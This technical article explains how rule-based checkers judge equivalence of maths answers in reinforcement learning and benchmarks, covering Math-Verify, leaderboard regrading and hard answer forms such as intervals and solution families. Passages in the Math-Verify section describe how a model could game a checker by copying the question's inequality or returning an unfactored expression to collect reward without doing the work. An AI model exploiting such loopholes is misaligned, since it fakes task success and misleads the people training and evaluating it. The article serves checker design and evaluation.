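# Answer-equivalence checkers and the exclusion of mathematics problems with complex answer forms

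## How a program decides whether two mathematical answers are the same

An answer-equivalence checker is a program that checks whether a language model's final answer to a mathematics problem is the same as a stored reference answer. Much of the literature calls it a verifier. The comparison is nearly trivial when the answer is a number such as 71. It is harder when the answer is an interval, a function or an infinite family of solutions, because two people can write the same correct answer with almost no characters in common.

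Checkers have two uses, the first of which is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts each problem many times, a checker scores every attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make accepted attempts more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training language models. In the older method, a second neural network, trained on human preferences, scores each response. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a fixed function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the approach famous in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They had the model write its final answer inside a box so that simple rules could check it. They did not use neural networks to score reasoning problems, because models in long training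 runs learn to exploit such networks. Most open reasoning models are now trained with RLVR, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on checker errors.

The other use is scoring benchmarks, the fixed problem sets people use to compare models. A faulty checker distorts these scores too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, replaced the checker behind its public leaderboard with Math-Verify and regraded all 3,751 models submitted. The same models scored an average of 4.66 points higher on the hard mathematics section, according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025).

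### Four steps from a response to a verdict

Most checkers are rule-based, meaning they use hand-written text rules and algebra routines, with no language model. The algebra usually comes from SymPy, an open-source Python library for symbolic mathematics. Suppose a problem asks for a probability and the stored reference answer is `1/2`. One model ends its response with "so the probability is 0.5" and another with `\frac{2}{4}`, the code for two over four in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. Both are right, unless the problem required lowest terms.

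The checker first extracts the final answer from the response by searching for a box, a fixed closing phrase or some other pattern. *Tulu 3* used one extraction routine, called "flex", both for training on the MATH dataset of competition problems and for scoring. Models often did not use the closing sentence they had been shown, so flex tries several patterns, including the text between the last two dollar signs. Switching to flex from a search for the closing sentence alone sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points.

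The program then cleans up the text, using rules that remove dollar signs, stray spaces, full stops and units, and correct common typing errors. For example, *Math-Verify* turns `frac13` into 1/3, according to its documentation.

The third step is parsing, which turns a string such as `\frac{2}{4}` into a mathematical object, here a fraction that SymPy can add, subtract and simplify. Parsing can visibly fail to produce an object, or it can produce the wrong one without warning. The old Hugging Face leaderboard parsed the equation of a plane, 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, as the number 0, and extracted nothing from a union of two intervals.

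Comparison is the last step, and many checkers run several tests, starting with the one that needs the least computation. The reference design in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests for an exact text match, then numerical closeness, then algebraic equivalence.

*Exact text match.* The strings `0.5` and `\frac{2}{4}` both differ from `1/2`, so this test rejects both correct answers.

*Numerical tolerance.* The checker converts each answer to a decimal and accepts the pair if the values differ by no more than a small margin, which is 0.01% of their size in Xin's design. Both `1/2` and `0.5` come to 0.5, so they pass. However, Python's ordinary conversion from text to number accepts `0.5` but raises an error on `1/2`, so a checker that runs this test on unparsed text never compares the values. The margin is also a convention, and the problem may not mention rounding. At 0.01%, the decimal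 0.33333 passes for 1/3 but 0.333 does not. *AutoVerifier* (2026) treats such unstated assumptions about acceptable precision as a separate source of checker errors.

In symbolic subtraction, SymPy subtracts one answer from the other, simplifies the result, and checks whether it is zero. Both 2/4 and 0.5 pass when compared with 1/2. This adds little for plain numbers, which can be compared as decimals, but it is useful for expressions in x, which have no single decimal value. For example, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are equal but differ as text. SymPy's `==` operator also reports them as different, because it compares structure, and one is a power while the other is a sum of three terms. The SymPy tutorial therefore recommends subtracting and simplifying, which gives zero in this case.

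Not every training run compares answers algebraically. The reinforcement learning library from PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, includes a reward function for the MATH dataset that does so only if the user has installed Math-Verify. Otherwise, it strips whitespace and compares the strings, so it marks 0.5 wrong when the reference answer is 1/2.

### Counting the errors

A checker can go wrong in two directions. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects; a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Take 1,000 responses, of which 600 are correct:

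| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 516 | 84 (false negatives) | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 4 (false positives) | 396 | 400 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, here 516/600, or 0.86. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 516/520, or 0.99. The counts are invented, but the rates are realistic. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* and found precision above 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86. An answer that these checkers accept is almost certainly right, but it is much less certain that a rejected answer is wrong.

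Published false negative figures can refer to either of two fractions with similar names. In the table, the checker rejects 14% of the correct answers (84 of 600), and 17.5% of its rejections are mistaken (84 of 480). The much-cited 38.5% in *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a share of rejections. That share depends on how often the model is correct as well as on the checker. If 900 of the 1,000 responses had been correct and the checker had kept the same error rates, 56% of its rejections would have been mistaken.

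### What a wrong verdict does in training

The effect of an error on training depends on how the algorithm turns verdicts into adjustments. The common choice in RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second large network to estimate how well the model ought to do on a problem. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same problem, called rollouts, and uses their average reward as the yardstick. If the group has G rollouts and rollout i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

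$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per question.

If a checker correctly grades eight rollouts, four right and four wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the checker instead rejects two of the correct rollouts because they state the answer in an unfamiliar way, the mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The two accepted rollouts now have an advantage of +1.73, and the two misgraded ones have −0.58, the same as the wrong rollouts. The model learns to avoid a correct answer, or at least that way of writing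 it.

If the checker rejects all four, every reward is 0 and equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. (Working versions of the formula add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Xu and colleagues stress that a group in which every rollout passes, or every rollout fails, gives the model nothing to learn from. The problem stays in the dataset and uses computing time without contributing to learning.

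False negatives do the most harm on hard problems, where few answers are correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. If one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, but a single false negative reduces that advantage to zero. Some later variants of GRPO leave out the division but still subtract the mean, so a group whose answers are all rejected still provides no training signal.

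How much this matters overall depends on whether the errors are random. Random errors would shrink the average gap in reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 1 minus the two error rates. The checker in the table rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, so the gap would be 0.85. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they survey that random errors mostly just slow learning. Errors caused by the form of an answer are not random. A checker that cannot parse intervals may grade every integer correctly and reject every rollout on every interval problem. Its recall over the whole dataset can still be fairly high even though the model learns nothing from the interval problems.

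### Why no set of rules is complete

People try to fix this by writing more rules, and for some objects that is enough. Every fraction has a standard form, lowest terms, so a program can reduce two fractions and then compare their digits. Polynomials also have a standard form, which a program can reach by multiplying everything out and collecting the terms.

Many other objects have no agreed standard form. A line in space has infinitely many parametrisations, since each can start from any point on the line and use any nonzero multiple of the direction vector. A rule writer has to pick a convention or write a specific test for lines, then do the same for planes, solution families of trigonometric equations, and so on. Other cases depend on context. Huang and colleagues give the examples of 0.5π and 90°, which match if the question is about an angle, and of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", where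 the program has to interpret the words.

Behind these practical gaps lies a theoretical one. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no program can decide equality for a fairly ordinary class of expressions. Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, states the class exactly. It contains every expression that one can build from

- the rational numbers, π and ln 2;
- the variable x;
- addition, multiplication and composition (putting one expression inside another);
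- the sine, exponential and absolute value functions.

Whether an expression E in this class is zero for every x is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every E in finitely many steps. Testing whether two expressions A and B in the class are equal is the same problem, since A equals B exactly when A − B is zero, and A − B is also in the class.

The proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. Expressions containing sines can therefore encode questions about whether an equation has whole-number solutions, and no algorithm can answer all such questions. It follows that no program can always tell whether an expression ever takes a negative value. But |E| − E is zero everywhere exactly when E is never negative, so a program that could always tell whether an expression is zero everywhere could also answer the undecidable question about signs.

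Restricting which functions an expression can contain doesn't always make questions about it decidable. Laczkovich (2003), in *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, considered sums and products of integers and the functions x, sin xⁿ and sin(x · sin xⁿ), with no π, logarithm or exponential. Even for this class, it is undecidable whether a function has a root or whether it ever takes a positive value. These questions differ from equality, but a checker for inequalities or solution sets might have to answer them.

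So subtract-and-simplify cannot be a perfect test. Every simplifier will fail to reach zero, or never finish, on some pairs of equal expressions, and practical checkers impose a time limit of a few seconds.

Far more checker errors arise in extraction, clean-up and parsing than from the limit described by Richardson's theorem. School and competition answers are mostly simple expressions, and subtraction is enough to compare most of them. Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning and counted how often checkers rejected them. For Math-Verify in its default configuration, whitespace and punctuation, such as a trailing full stop, accounted for 93.0% of the failures on input within its stated scope. These rewrites are artificial, and real models will not produce them in the same proportions.

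### The difficult forms, and what happens to them

Today's checkers can compare whole numbers with little difficulty, as well as decimals and fractions once a parser has read them. The complex forms are sets, intervals and unions of intervals, matrices, equations and inequalities, functions, parametrised families (answers containing a free constant or integer), and long expressions that can be rearranged in many ways. Unlike a number, which is a single value, these forms have structure. The members of a set can be listed in any order, an interval may or may not include its endpoints, and the writer chooses the name and range of a family's parameter.

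When a checker handles one of these forms badly, one of two things tends to happen to the problems that use it.

Sometimes a problem is kept, but the checker marks correct answers to it wrong. In Hugging Face's regrading, algebra scores rose by 8.27 points and prealgebra scores by 6.93, the largest gains of any topic. Hugging Face believes this is because many answers in those topics are sets or matrices. It did not measure this, but the explanation fits the failures it lists.

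In other cases, dataset builders remove the problem. Xu and colleagues write that training and evaluation sets often exclude problems whose answers involve ordinary words or complicated LaTeX, because rules struggle to check them. They worry that models then get no practice on such problems and researchers learn nothing about how models do on them. Removal is also harder to detect than misgrading, because a rejected answer usually stays in a log, where someone can regrade it with a better checker, but a problem that never entered the dataset leaves no such record. Only 0.1% of the answers Xin drew from three standard collections used set or interval notation, too few to test, so Xin had to write synthetic ones. This figure doesn't distinguish problems that builders removed from problems that nobody put in, since textbook and contest authors also like numerical answers.

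Misgrading can also cause a problem to be removed from a dataset. Dataset builders often estimate a problem's difficulty by running a model on it repeatedly and recording how often the checker accepts the answer. If the checker rejects every correct answer, the problem gets a success rate of zero, and builders who discard problems that look impossible or mislabelled will discard it too.

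## How Math-Verify turns two strings into a verdict

Math-Verify is a recent grader in a line that began in 2021 with a program that did no algebra. That program accompanied MATH, a collection of 12,500 high school competition problems introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). The paper states that the dataset's answers are "unique after normalization", meaning that once a program has tidied up the text, each answer can be written in only one way, so comparing characters is enough.

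The program tidies each string through a series of replacements. It deletes degree signs, dollar signs, percent signs, trailing units and spaces. It also adds a zero before a bare decimal point, removes a short left-hand side such as "x =", and repairs roots and fractions. Code comments in a later copy, *HRA / llama /inference /util.py*, show that `\frac1{72}` works but `\frac{72}1` doesn't, and that a line written only for 0.5 converts it to one half. No line does this for 0.25, so the original grader never matches it with 1/4. AG2's *is_equiv*, the documentation of another copy, lists units, fractions, square roots and superfluous LaTeX as the formatting differences that the function ignores.

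A year later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva models, introduced SymPy into the grading. Every example in the prompt ended with "The final answer is ANSWER. I hope it is correct." The grader searched each response for that sentence, cleaned up the text in place of ANSWER, and used SymPy to test whether it equalled the reference answer. On MATH, the SymPy test raised accuracy by only around 1%, which suggests that the string rules had already matched most of the correct answers that SymPy could read.

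### The grader that other projects copied

Later projects took over this code and added to it. One result is `math_equal`, a function in the evaluation code for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models. Comments in the code credit the MATH release and four other projects, including ToRA and DeepSeek-Math. The function compares two answers in this order:

1. It ignores capitals and outer spaces and accepts the pair if the text is the same. If the reference answer is a letter from A to E, it looks for that letter in the model's answer.
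2. It removes commas and tries to read both answers as numbers. If this works, it accepts a model's answer within 0.01% of the reference answer, of a hundredth of it, or of a hundred times it, to allow for percentages. Otherwise it rejects the answer and stops.
3. It strips brackets and compares the text again.
4. If both answers are in round or square brackets, it splits them at the commas and runs the whole procedure on each pair of parts.
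5. It does the same for the entries of two matrices.
6. If both answers are equations, it moves everything to one side and tests whether the results are equal or differ only in sign. If only one is an equation and has a short left-hand side, as in x = 5, it compares the right-hand side with the other answer.
7. Finally, it tries up to three parsers and has SymPy compare the results, by structure, by simplifying the difference, and then as decimals. A caller can limit this step to one second.

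The order matters because step 2 can end the comparison. Suppose an equation has the roots 3 and 5 and the reference answer is `3,5`. Without commas, the reference becomes 35 and a model's answer of `5,3` becomes 53, so the correct answer fails immediately. Step 4, by contrast, can accept wrong answers. It ignores the kind of bracket, so the open interval (0, 1) matches the closed interval [0, 1]. The allowance for percentages also lets 200 and 0.02 match a reference answer of 2.

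The rules can change each time someone copies the code. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* is a shortened version of the Qwen2.5-Math code that drops some of the conditional logic. The copy with the comment about 0.5 used to compare the two raw strings whenever the clean-up raised an error, as a commented-out line still shows. It now mistakenly compares the first string with itself, so it accepts any answer on which the clean-up fails. Zhang, Li and Fan (2024), in *MARIO Eval*, complained that researchers change such scripts without systematically reporting it, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

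### From a response to a SymPy object

Hugging Face published Math-Verify in January 2025 as a general replacement for these scripts. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists 17 versions over the following year. As of April 2026, the newest version there was 0.9.0, released on 10 January 2026.

*Math-Verify* searches for an answer with a list of patterns, ordered from the most specific answer format to the loosest. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first. It keeps the first match that it can convert to a SymPy object. A user can have it look for LaTeX, plain expressions such as `1/2`, or fixed strings such as the letters of multiple-choice options. The default is the first two. Hugging Face advises in the documentation against combining letters with either of the others, since the program may mistake a stray "A" in the text for the answer. Xin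 found that a LaTeX setting and a plain-expression setting gave different verdicts on 49.9% of pairs of equivalent answers.

If a model boxed 1, then revised its answer and boxed 2, early versions of Math-Verify read the answer as "1,2". Hugging Face's *Releases* lists this as fixed in version 0.4.1. For new projects, Hugging Face recommends telling the model to box its answer and setting Math-Verify to look for boxed answers first.

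A separate package, *latex2sympy2_extended*, converts the LaTeX into SymPy objects. It uses a grammar, a set of rules for how expressions are built from smaller ones. A rule might define a fraction as a numerator and a denominator, each of which can be any expression, including another fraction. ANTLR, a tool that builds parsers from grammars, generates code that arranges the text into a tree, and further Python code turns the tree into SymPy objects. For example, the package converts `\frac{d}{dx}(x^{2}+x)` to `Derivative(x**2 + x, x)` rather than to a fraction.

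Parsing with a grammar is the main technical difference from `math_equal`, which looks for commas and brackets in the text and would cut a list of points at every comma. A grammar keeps each point together, but it still needs conventions for ambiguous input. Math-Verify reads `1,233` as a single number when it stands alone, but doesn't support the comma in `1,233x`. The package works with three versions of ANTLR's supporting library, and Hugging Face recommends always specifying one. Xin fixed the version for the audit because the checker's behaviour differs between them.

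### Comparing the two objects

Math-Verify first compares the cleaned-up text and then the structure of the SymPy objects, which is enough to match a + b with b + a. For numbers, it then checks whether the values agree to a set precision, and finally whether their difference simplifies to zero.

Math-Verify's precision is set in decimal places, so the allowance stays the same size for large numbers, while the 0.01% margin in `math_equal` grows with them. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, a wrapper around Math-Verify, uses six decimal places by default. When Xin tested a checker with a 0.01% margin, it accepted every answer that was off by one once the reference answer reached 10,000.

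Math-Verify puts equations and inequalities into a standard arrangement, so a ≤ b matches b ≥ a. For two sets, it tests whether they are equal and whether their symmetric difference, the elements that belong to only one of them, is empty. It can also compare finite sets element by element and intervals by their endpoints, with the same tolerance for rounding. For matrices, it checks the shape and then each entry. Because SymPy carries out the set operations, the reference answer {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} matches {1, 2, 3, 4}, which text clean-up alone could not achieve.

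Math-Verify limits the time for both parsing and comparison. The documented limit for a symbolic comparison is five seconds, according to Xin. The limits rely on an operating-system alarm signal that works only in a program's main thread. MaxwellJryao, in *[reward] fix*, explains that verl, a reinforcement learning library, calls the checker from other threads, where setting the alarm raises an error. An earlier repair switched the limits off, but the process computing rewards could then hang indefinitely on a complicated answer. MaxwellJryao proposes running each check in a separate process, where the alarm works, with an outer limit of 30 seconds.

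By default, Math-Verify hides internal errors in parsing or comparison and continues running, so the training code can receive the same result for a crash as for a wrong answer. Version 0.8.0 added an option to pass these errors to the calling program.

### Why swapping the two answers can change the verdict

Equality is symmetric, but Math-Verify's `verify(reference, answer)` is not. The documentation gives two cases:

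| Reference answer | Model's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 < x < 2 | (1, 2) | accept |
| (1, 2) | 1 < x < 2 | reject |
| 101 | a + 2z = 2z + a = 101 | accept |
| a + 2z = 2z + a = 101 | 101 | reject |

Math-Verify rejects any inequality when the reference answer is an interval, so that a model can't earn reward in training by copying the question. Suppose the problem is to solve x² < 4 and the reference answer is the interval (−2, 2). To compare an inequality with an interval, a checker has to solve the inequality. If the model simply answered x² < 4, the checker would solve it, get (−2, 2), and accept. The model would earn the full reward without doing any mathematics, and training would make it more likely to copy the next inequality.

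The rule also rejects a correct answer when a model solves the problem and writes −2 < x < 2. It does only harm when the question gives no inequality to copy, as when it simply asks for the domain of a function. A user can turn the rule off with the setting `allow_set_relation_comp`, which permits the comparison in both directions. That seems reasonable for scoring a finished model on a benchmark, since the model gets no reward from which to learn to copy. In training, whether to turn it off depends on what the problems ask.

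A model that writes a chain of equations such as a + 2z = 2z + a = 101 might mean it as working that leads to the number 101, or might mean the equation itself as the answer. Math-Verify uses the reference answer to decide. It treats the chain as working if the reference answer is a number, but rejects a bare number if the reference answer is a chain. Hugging Face assumes that the reference answers have already been cleaned. If a dataset's reference answers still included the working, Math-Verify would reject responses that give only the result.

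A programmer who passes the two arguments in the wrong order reverses both rules. The program then accepts the copied inequality.

Subtraction leaves a similar loophole that the interval rule doesn't cover. If a problem asks for the factors of 36 − 4x² and the reference answer is 4(3 − x)(3 + x), a model can return 36 − 4x² unchanged and pass, because the difference between the two expressions is zero. The same applies to many problems that ask the model to simplify or expand an expression, because the task is to change the form and the checker is built to ignore form.

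Hugging Face also recommends treating malformed LaTeX more strictly in training than in evaluation. Repairing a malformed fraction makes sense when scoring a benchmark, since the aim is to find out whether the model got the answer right. For training rewards, Hugging Face advises switching that repair off so that models learn to write valid LaTeX.

### Choosing the comparison by type

A parser also has to determine what type of object a string represents. The string (1, 3) could be a point or an open interval, and often only the question shows which. MARIO Eval, which is older than Math-Verify, determines the type in a separate step. Zhang and colleagues defined ten types (real numbers, complex numbers, sets, intervals, vectors, matrices, expressions, functions, equations and inequalities) and an eleventh category for everything else.

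Math-Verify uses simple rules to classify the expected answer based on both answers, then runs the comparison for that type. It has basic comparison functions only for real numbers and expressions. For other types, it splits the object into parts and compares them using these two functions. For example, it matches the midpoint (1, 9/2) with (1.0, 4.5) by comparing each coordinate, although the MATH and ToRA graders both rejected this match.

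If the comparison fails or raises an error, the user can bring in a language model. The model reads the question and the expected answer and assigns a type again. The program then repeats the comparison with that type. If the second comparison rejects the answer, the rejection is final. The language model judges equivalence itself only if the second comparison raises an error. Zhang and colleagues limited its role this way because language models sometimes make things up.

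They tested the design by hand-labelling model answers to the MATH test set and to English versions of 2023 questions from the gaokao, China's university entrance exam. The table shows how often each checker agreed with the human verdict:

| Checker | MATH | Gaokao 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH release | 92.51% | 91.39% |
| ToRA | 86.08% | 87.24% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 86.46% | 88.43% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | 95.03% | 93.77% |
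| MARIO Eval, rules only | 97.23% | 96.74% |
| with the language model assigning types | 97.88% | 97.33% |
| with the language model also judging equivalence | 98.59% | 97.03% |

The 2021 string grader did better than two more elaborate graders derived from it. The test may have favoured the 2021 grader, because the answers came from a model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on MATH's solutions, and such a model probably writes answers the way the dataset does.

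Most of the improvement over the older graders came from the typed rules, not the language model. But the language model helped weaker checkers a lot. Adding the same fallback to ToRA's grader raised its agreement on MATH from 86.08% to 96.69%. The slight fall on the gaokao questions in the last row is about one problem. These agreement rates cover all answers, and most MATH answers are simple, so the rates don't show how each checker did on intervals or sets. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models.

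### Regrading the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's regrading of its leaderboard in February 2025 is the largest published demonstration of how changing the checker can affect scores. The mathematics section had 1,324 problems from the hardest level of MATH. Each model received five worked examples and had to end its response with the sentence from the Minerva paper. The old checker then parsed the answer with SymPy.

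Errors occurred at every stage. Some models used different wording to introduce their answers or put them in a box, and the checker extracted nothing. It also failed to parse `100%`, a matrix, and the number 23 in LaTeX delimiters. Even when it had both answers, it rejected 0.333333 as a match for 1/3, k = 1 for 1, and {1} ∪ {1, 4} for {1, 4}.

On average, each model got credit for 61 more problems, but the gains varied widely. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. On the algebra sections, a few models gained nearly 90 points. Hugging Face had noticed the problem because Qwen models scored much lower on the leaderboard than in their developers' own tests. After the regrading, Nvidia's AceMath models led the mathematics ranking, with models derived from Qwen just behind. The top four places in the overall ranking stayed the same, but many models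 further down rose by 200 places or more.

Only part of this has to do with complex answer forms. Hugging Face attributes DeepSeek's gain to boxed answers, which the old checker couldn't extract whatever their form. Hugging Face changed extraction, parsing and comparison together and didn't report how much each contributed. The old checker was also unusually strict. In the comparison published with *Math-Verify*, the grader labelled "Harness" gives a score of 8.02%, Qwen's grader 12.88% and Math-Verify 13.28%. Qwen's grader, with all its shortcuts, came within half a point of Math-Verify. A higher score doesn't by itself prove that a checker is more accurate, because wrongly accepted answers also raise it. Hugging Face's account of the regrading includes no hand check of the newly accepted answers.

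## Five kinds of answer that checkers misjudge

An overall score doesn't show why a checker rejected a particular correct answer. After extracting the answer, the program can still fail at parsing or at comparison. In a parsing failure, it converts one of the answers into the wrong object or into nothing. In a comparison failure, it has the right two objects but fails to establish that they match. One can tell these failures apart by carefully entering both answers into SymPy by hand. If the comparison then succeeds, the parser was at fault, and a new grammar or clean-up rule might fix the problem. If it still fails, a better parser won't help.

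### Sets and ordered lists

Suppose a problem asks for the roots of x² − 3x + 2 = 0, the reference answer is `{1,2}`, and a model writes "x = 1 or x = 2". The parser needs a rule that "or" joins two solutions into one answer. Without it, the parser may keep only one of the equations, and the checker then compares {1, 2} with a single number. *Math-Verify* converts a lone assignment such as x = 1 to the number 1, but its LaTeX extraction searches only inside LaTeX delimiters, so it misses an x = 1 typed as ordinary text.

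The roots of x² − 6x + 7 = 0 are 3 ± √2. This one expression stands for two numbers, so the parser has to expand it into {3 − √2, 3 + √2}. Answers with more than one plus-minus sign can be ambiguous even to a person. For example, (±1, ±2) might mean two points or four.

These are all parsing failures. Once both answers have been parsed into finite sets, comparing them is easy because the order of the members doesn't matter. SymPy can also rewrite a finite set as equalities joined by logical operators, as in "x = 1 or x = 2", according to the *Sets* page of its documentation.

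However, the checker first has to determine whether the answer is a set. One problem in the data of Zhang and colleagues asks for all possible values of b, separated by commas. The reference answer is `6,-2`, but the MATH and ToRA graders both marked the model's answer of `-2,6` wrong. Requiring the same order would be correct for a point in the plane, since (6, −2) and (−2, 6) are different points. Pita's *math grader* requires tuples to match in order, which is right for coordinates but wrong for a list of roots in round brackets. Some answers need both conventions. For example, the solutions of x² = 1 and y = 2x are the points (1, 2) and (−1, −2), which can be listed in either order as long as the numbers within each point aren't swapped.

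Sets also discard repetition. If a matrix has the eigenvalues 1, 1 and 2, the set of its eigenvalues is {1, 2}. A checker that compares sets will accept "1, 2" even when the problem requires each eigenvalue to be listed as many times as it occurs.

### Intervals and points

The function 1/√(x − 2) has the domain (2, ∞), which a model could also write as x > 2 or x ∈ (2, ∞). Xu and colleagues say that notation differences often cause false negatives, and give intervals versus inequalities as their example.

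Some of these pairs would match with a little more clean-up. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, the reference answer was x ∈ [−2, 1) and the model wrote [−2, 1). The MATH and ToRA graders rejected the model's answer, though a rule that drops "x ∈" would have made the two identical.

Comparing (2, ∞) with x > 2 can fail even when a parser reads both correctly, because one is an interval and the other is an inequality. The checker can't subtract one from the other, so it has to convert one first. SymPy has a function that rewrites an interval as inequalities. Math-Verify makes the conversion too, but by default only when the reference answer is the inequality.

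The conversion assumes that x can be any real number. If the problem is about integers, x > 2 and x ≥ 3 are the same answer, but they convert to different intervals, (2, ∞) and [3, ∞). The checker would need the question as input to make the right comparison.

The string (2, 3) is hard to parse because it could be an open interval or a point. The ambiguity does no harm if the reference answer and the model's answer are both `(2,3)`, because the checker misreads both in the same way. It matters when one of the answers is unambiguous, for example if the model writes 2 < x < 3 or x = 2, y = 3.

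A misreading can also produce false positives. SymPy returns the empty set for an interval whose left end is greater than its right end. A checker that treated every pair of numbers in round brackets as an interval would therefore turn the points (3, 2) and (5, 1) into the same empty set and accept one as a match for the other.

### Functions that solve an equation

A problem might ask for all continuous functions f on the real numbers with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The solutions are f(x) = cx, where c is any real number. A model could equally well write f(t) = kt, or f(x) = x·f(1), since setting x = 1 gives c = f(1).

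The parser first has to determine whether f(x) in LaTeX means a function applied to x or a number f times x. SymPy's *Parsing* points out this ambiguity, and one of SymPy's LaTeX parsers can report the ambiguity or return every possible reading. *latex2sympy2_extended* lists expressions such as f(x) and g(x, y) among those it can read as functions. If a parser reads f(1) as multiplication, the expression becomes f.

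Subtraction fails even with perfect parsing, because the difference cx − kt contains four unrelated symbols and nothing cancels. The checker has to treat x and t as placeholders, and c and k as names for an arbitrary constant. It could find the placeholder in the brackets on the left-hand side and rename it, then rename the constants in order of appearance. That would match cx with kt, but it would not match cx with x·f(1).

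Renaming also creates a risk of false positives. If the problem defines a number a and the correct answer is f(x) = ax, then f(x) = bx is wrong. A checker that sees only the two answers can't determine whether a letter was defined in the problem or introduced in the solution.

Another approach is to ignore the reference answer and substitute the model's answer into the equation. Suppose a model answers f(x) = |c|x, with c any real number. Then

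$$f(x+y) = |c|(x+y) = |c|x + |c|y = f(x) + f(y),$$

so the answer passes. But it is wrong, because |c| is never negative and the answer misses every line with a negative slope. The single function f(x) = 3x passes for the same reason. Substitution establishes that everything in the answer is a solution, but not that every solution is in the answer.

To test for missing solutions, the checker has to work in the other direction and find, for each slope c in the reference answer, a value of k that gives the same function in the model's answer. If the model's answer is |k|x, the checker would find the error, because |k| = −1 has no solution. If it is k³x, the answer is correct, because every real c has a real cube root. How hard it is to find k depends on how the constants enter the answer.

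An answer that is a single function is much easier to check. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference answer is the tangent line y = (e/4)x + e/4, and a model wrote f(x) = e(x + 1)/4. The older graders rejected this answer too, but a checker that removes the names y and f(x) can subtract the right-hand sides and get zero.

### Families of solutions

Solving cos 2x = 0 gives 2x = π/2 + nπ, so x = π/4 + nπ/2, where n is any integer. Two other correct ways to write this are ±π/4 + nπ and 3π/4 + nπ/2. All three describe the points π/4, 3π/4, 5π/4, 7π/4 and so on in both directions.

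Subtracting the first formula from the last gives

$$\left(\frac{3\pi}{4} + \frac{n\pi}{2}\right) - \left(\frac{\pi}{4} + \frac{n\pi}{2}\right) = \frac{\pi}{2}.$$

The difference between the formulas doesn't simplify to zero, so a subtract-and-simplify checker rejects a correct answer. SymPy does the algebra correctly, but the checker is testing whether the formulas give the same number for each n, when the answer depends only on which numbers occur for some n.

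A checker can test families like these exactly. The formula a + nb describes points spaced b apart, so adding a whole multiple of b to a gives the same set. Dividing 3π/4 by π/2 leaves a remainder of π/4, which turns the third formula into the first. The version with the plus-minus sign has spacing π, so the checker has to rewrite the others with that spacing and list the points from 0 up to π, which are π/4 and 3π/4 in every case.

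SymPy does part of this work by converting linear expressions over the integers to a standard form. Its documentation gives the example of −2x + 5 becoming 2x + 1, both of which describe the odd numbers. To use this conversion, the checker has to build sets from the two answers instead of subtracting one formula from the other. The parser must therefore determine that the variable stands for every integer, which the model may have stated in words or not at all.

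SymPy's solver can return a family of solutions in a form that a textbook would be unlikely to use. SymPy's *Solveset and Solver Discussion* records that, for sin 3x = 1, a proposed change to the solver returned the union of three families, −π/2 + 2nπ, π/6 + 2nπ and 5π/6 + 2nπ. The single formula π/6 + 2nπ/3 covers them all. The contributor thought the three-family answer seemed correct but wanted something better.

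Differential equations lead to families with several constants. The equation y″ = y has the general solution C₁eˣ + C₂e⁻ˣ, which many textbooks write as A cosh x + B sinh x. Since cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2 and sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2,

$$A\cosh x + B\sinh x = \frac{A+B}{2}\,e^x + \frac{A-B}{2}\,e^{-x}.$$

So C₁ = (A + B)/2 and C₂ = (A − B)/2, and conversely A = C₁ + C₂ and B = C₁ − C₂. Each choice of one pair corresponds to exactly one choice of the other, so the families are the same. Renaming the constants would not reveal this, because each new constant combines both old ones.

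Substitution can be made into a complete test here, because the general solution of a second-order linear equation like this one combines exactly two independent functions. The checker can confirm that cosh x and sinh x each solve the equation and that neither is a constant multiple of the other. Counting constants isn't enough, because an answer such as Aeˣ + Beˣ⁺¹ has two constants and satisfies the equation, but it equals (A + eB)eˣ, so it has only one independent constant and misses e⁻ˣ. Most nonlinear equations have no such rule, and a checker would have to look for missing solutions another way.

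### Expressions with many equivalent forms

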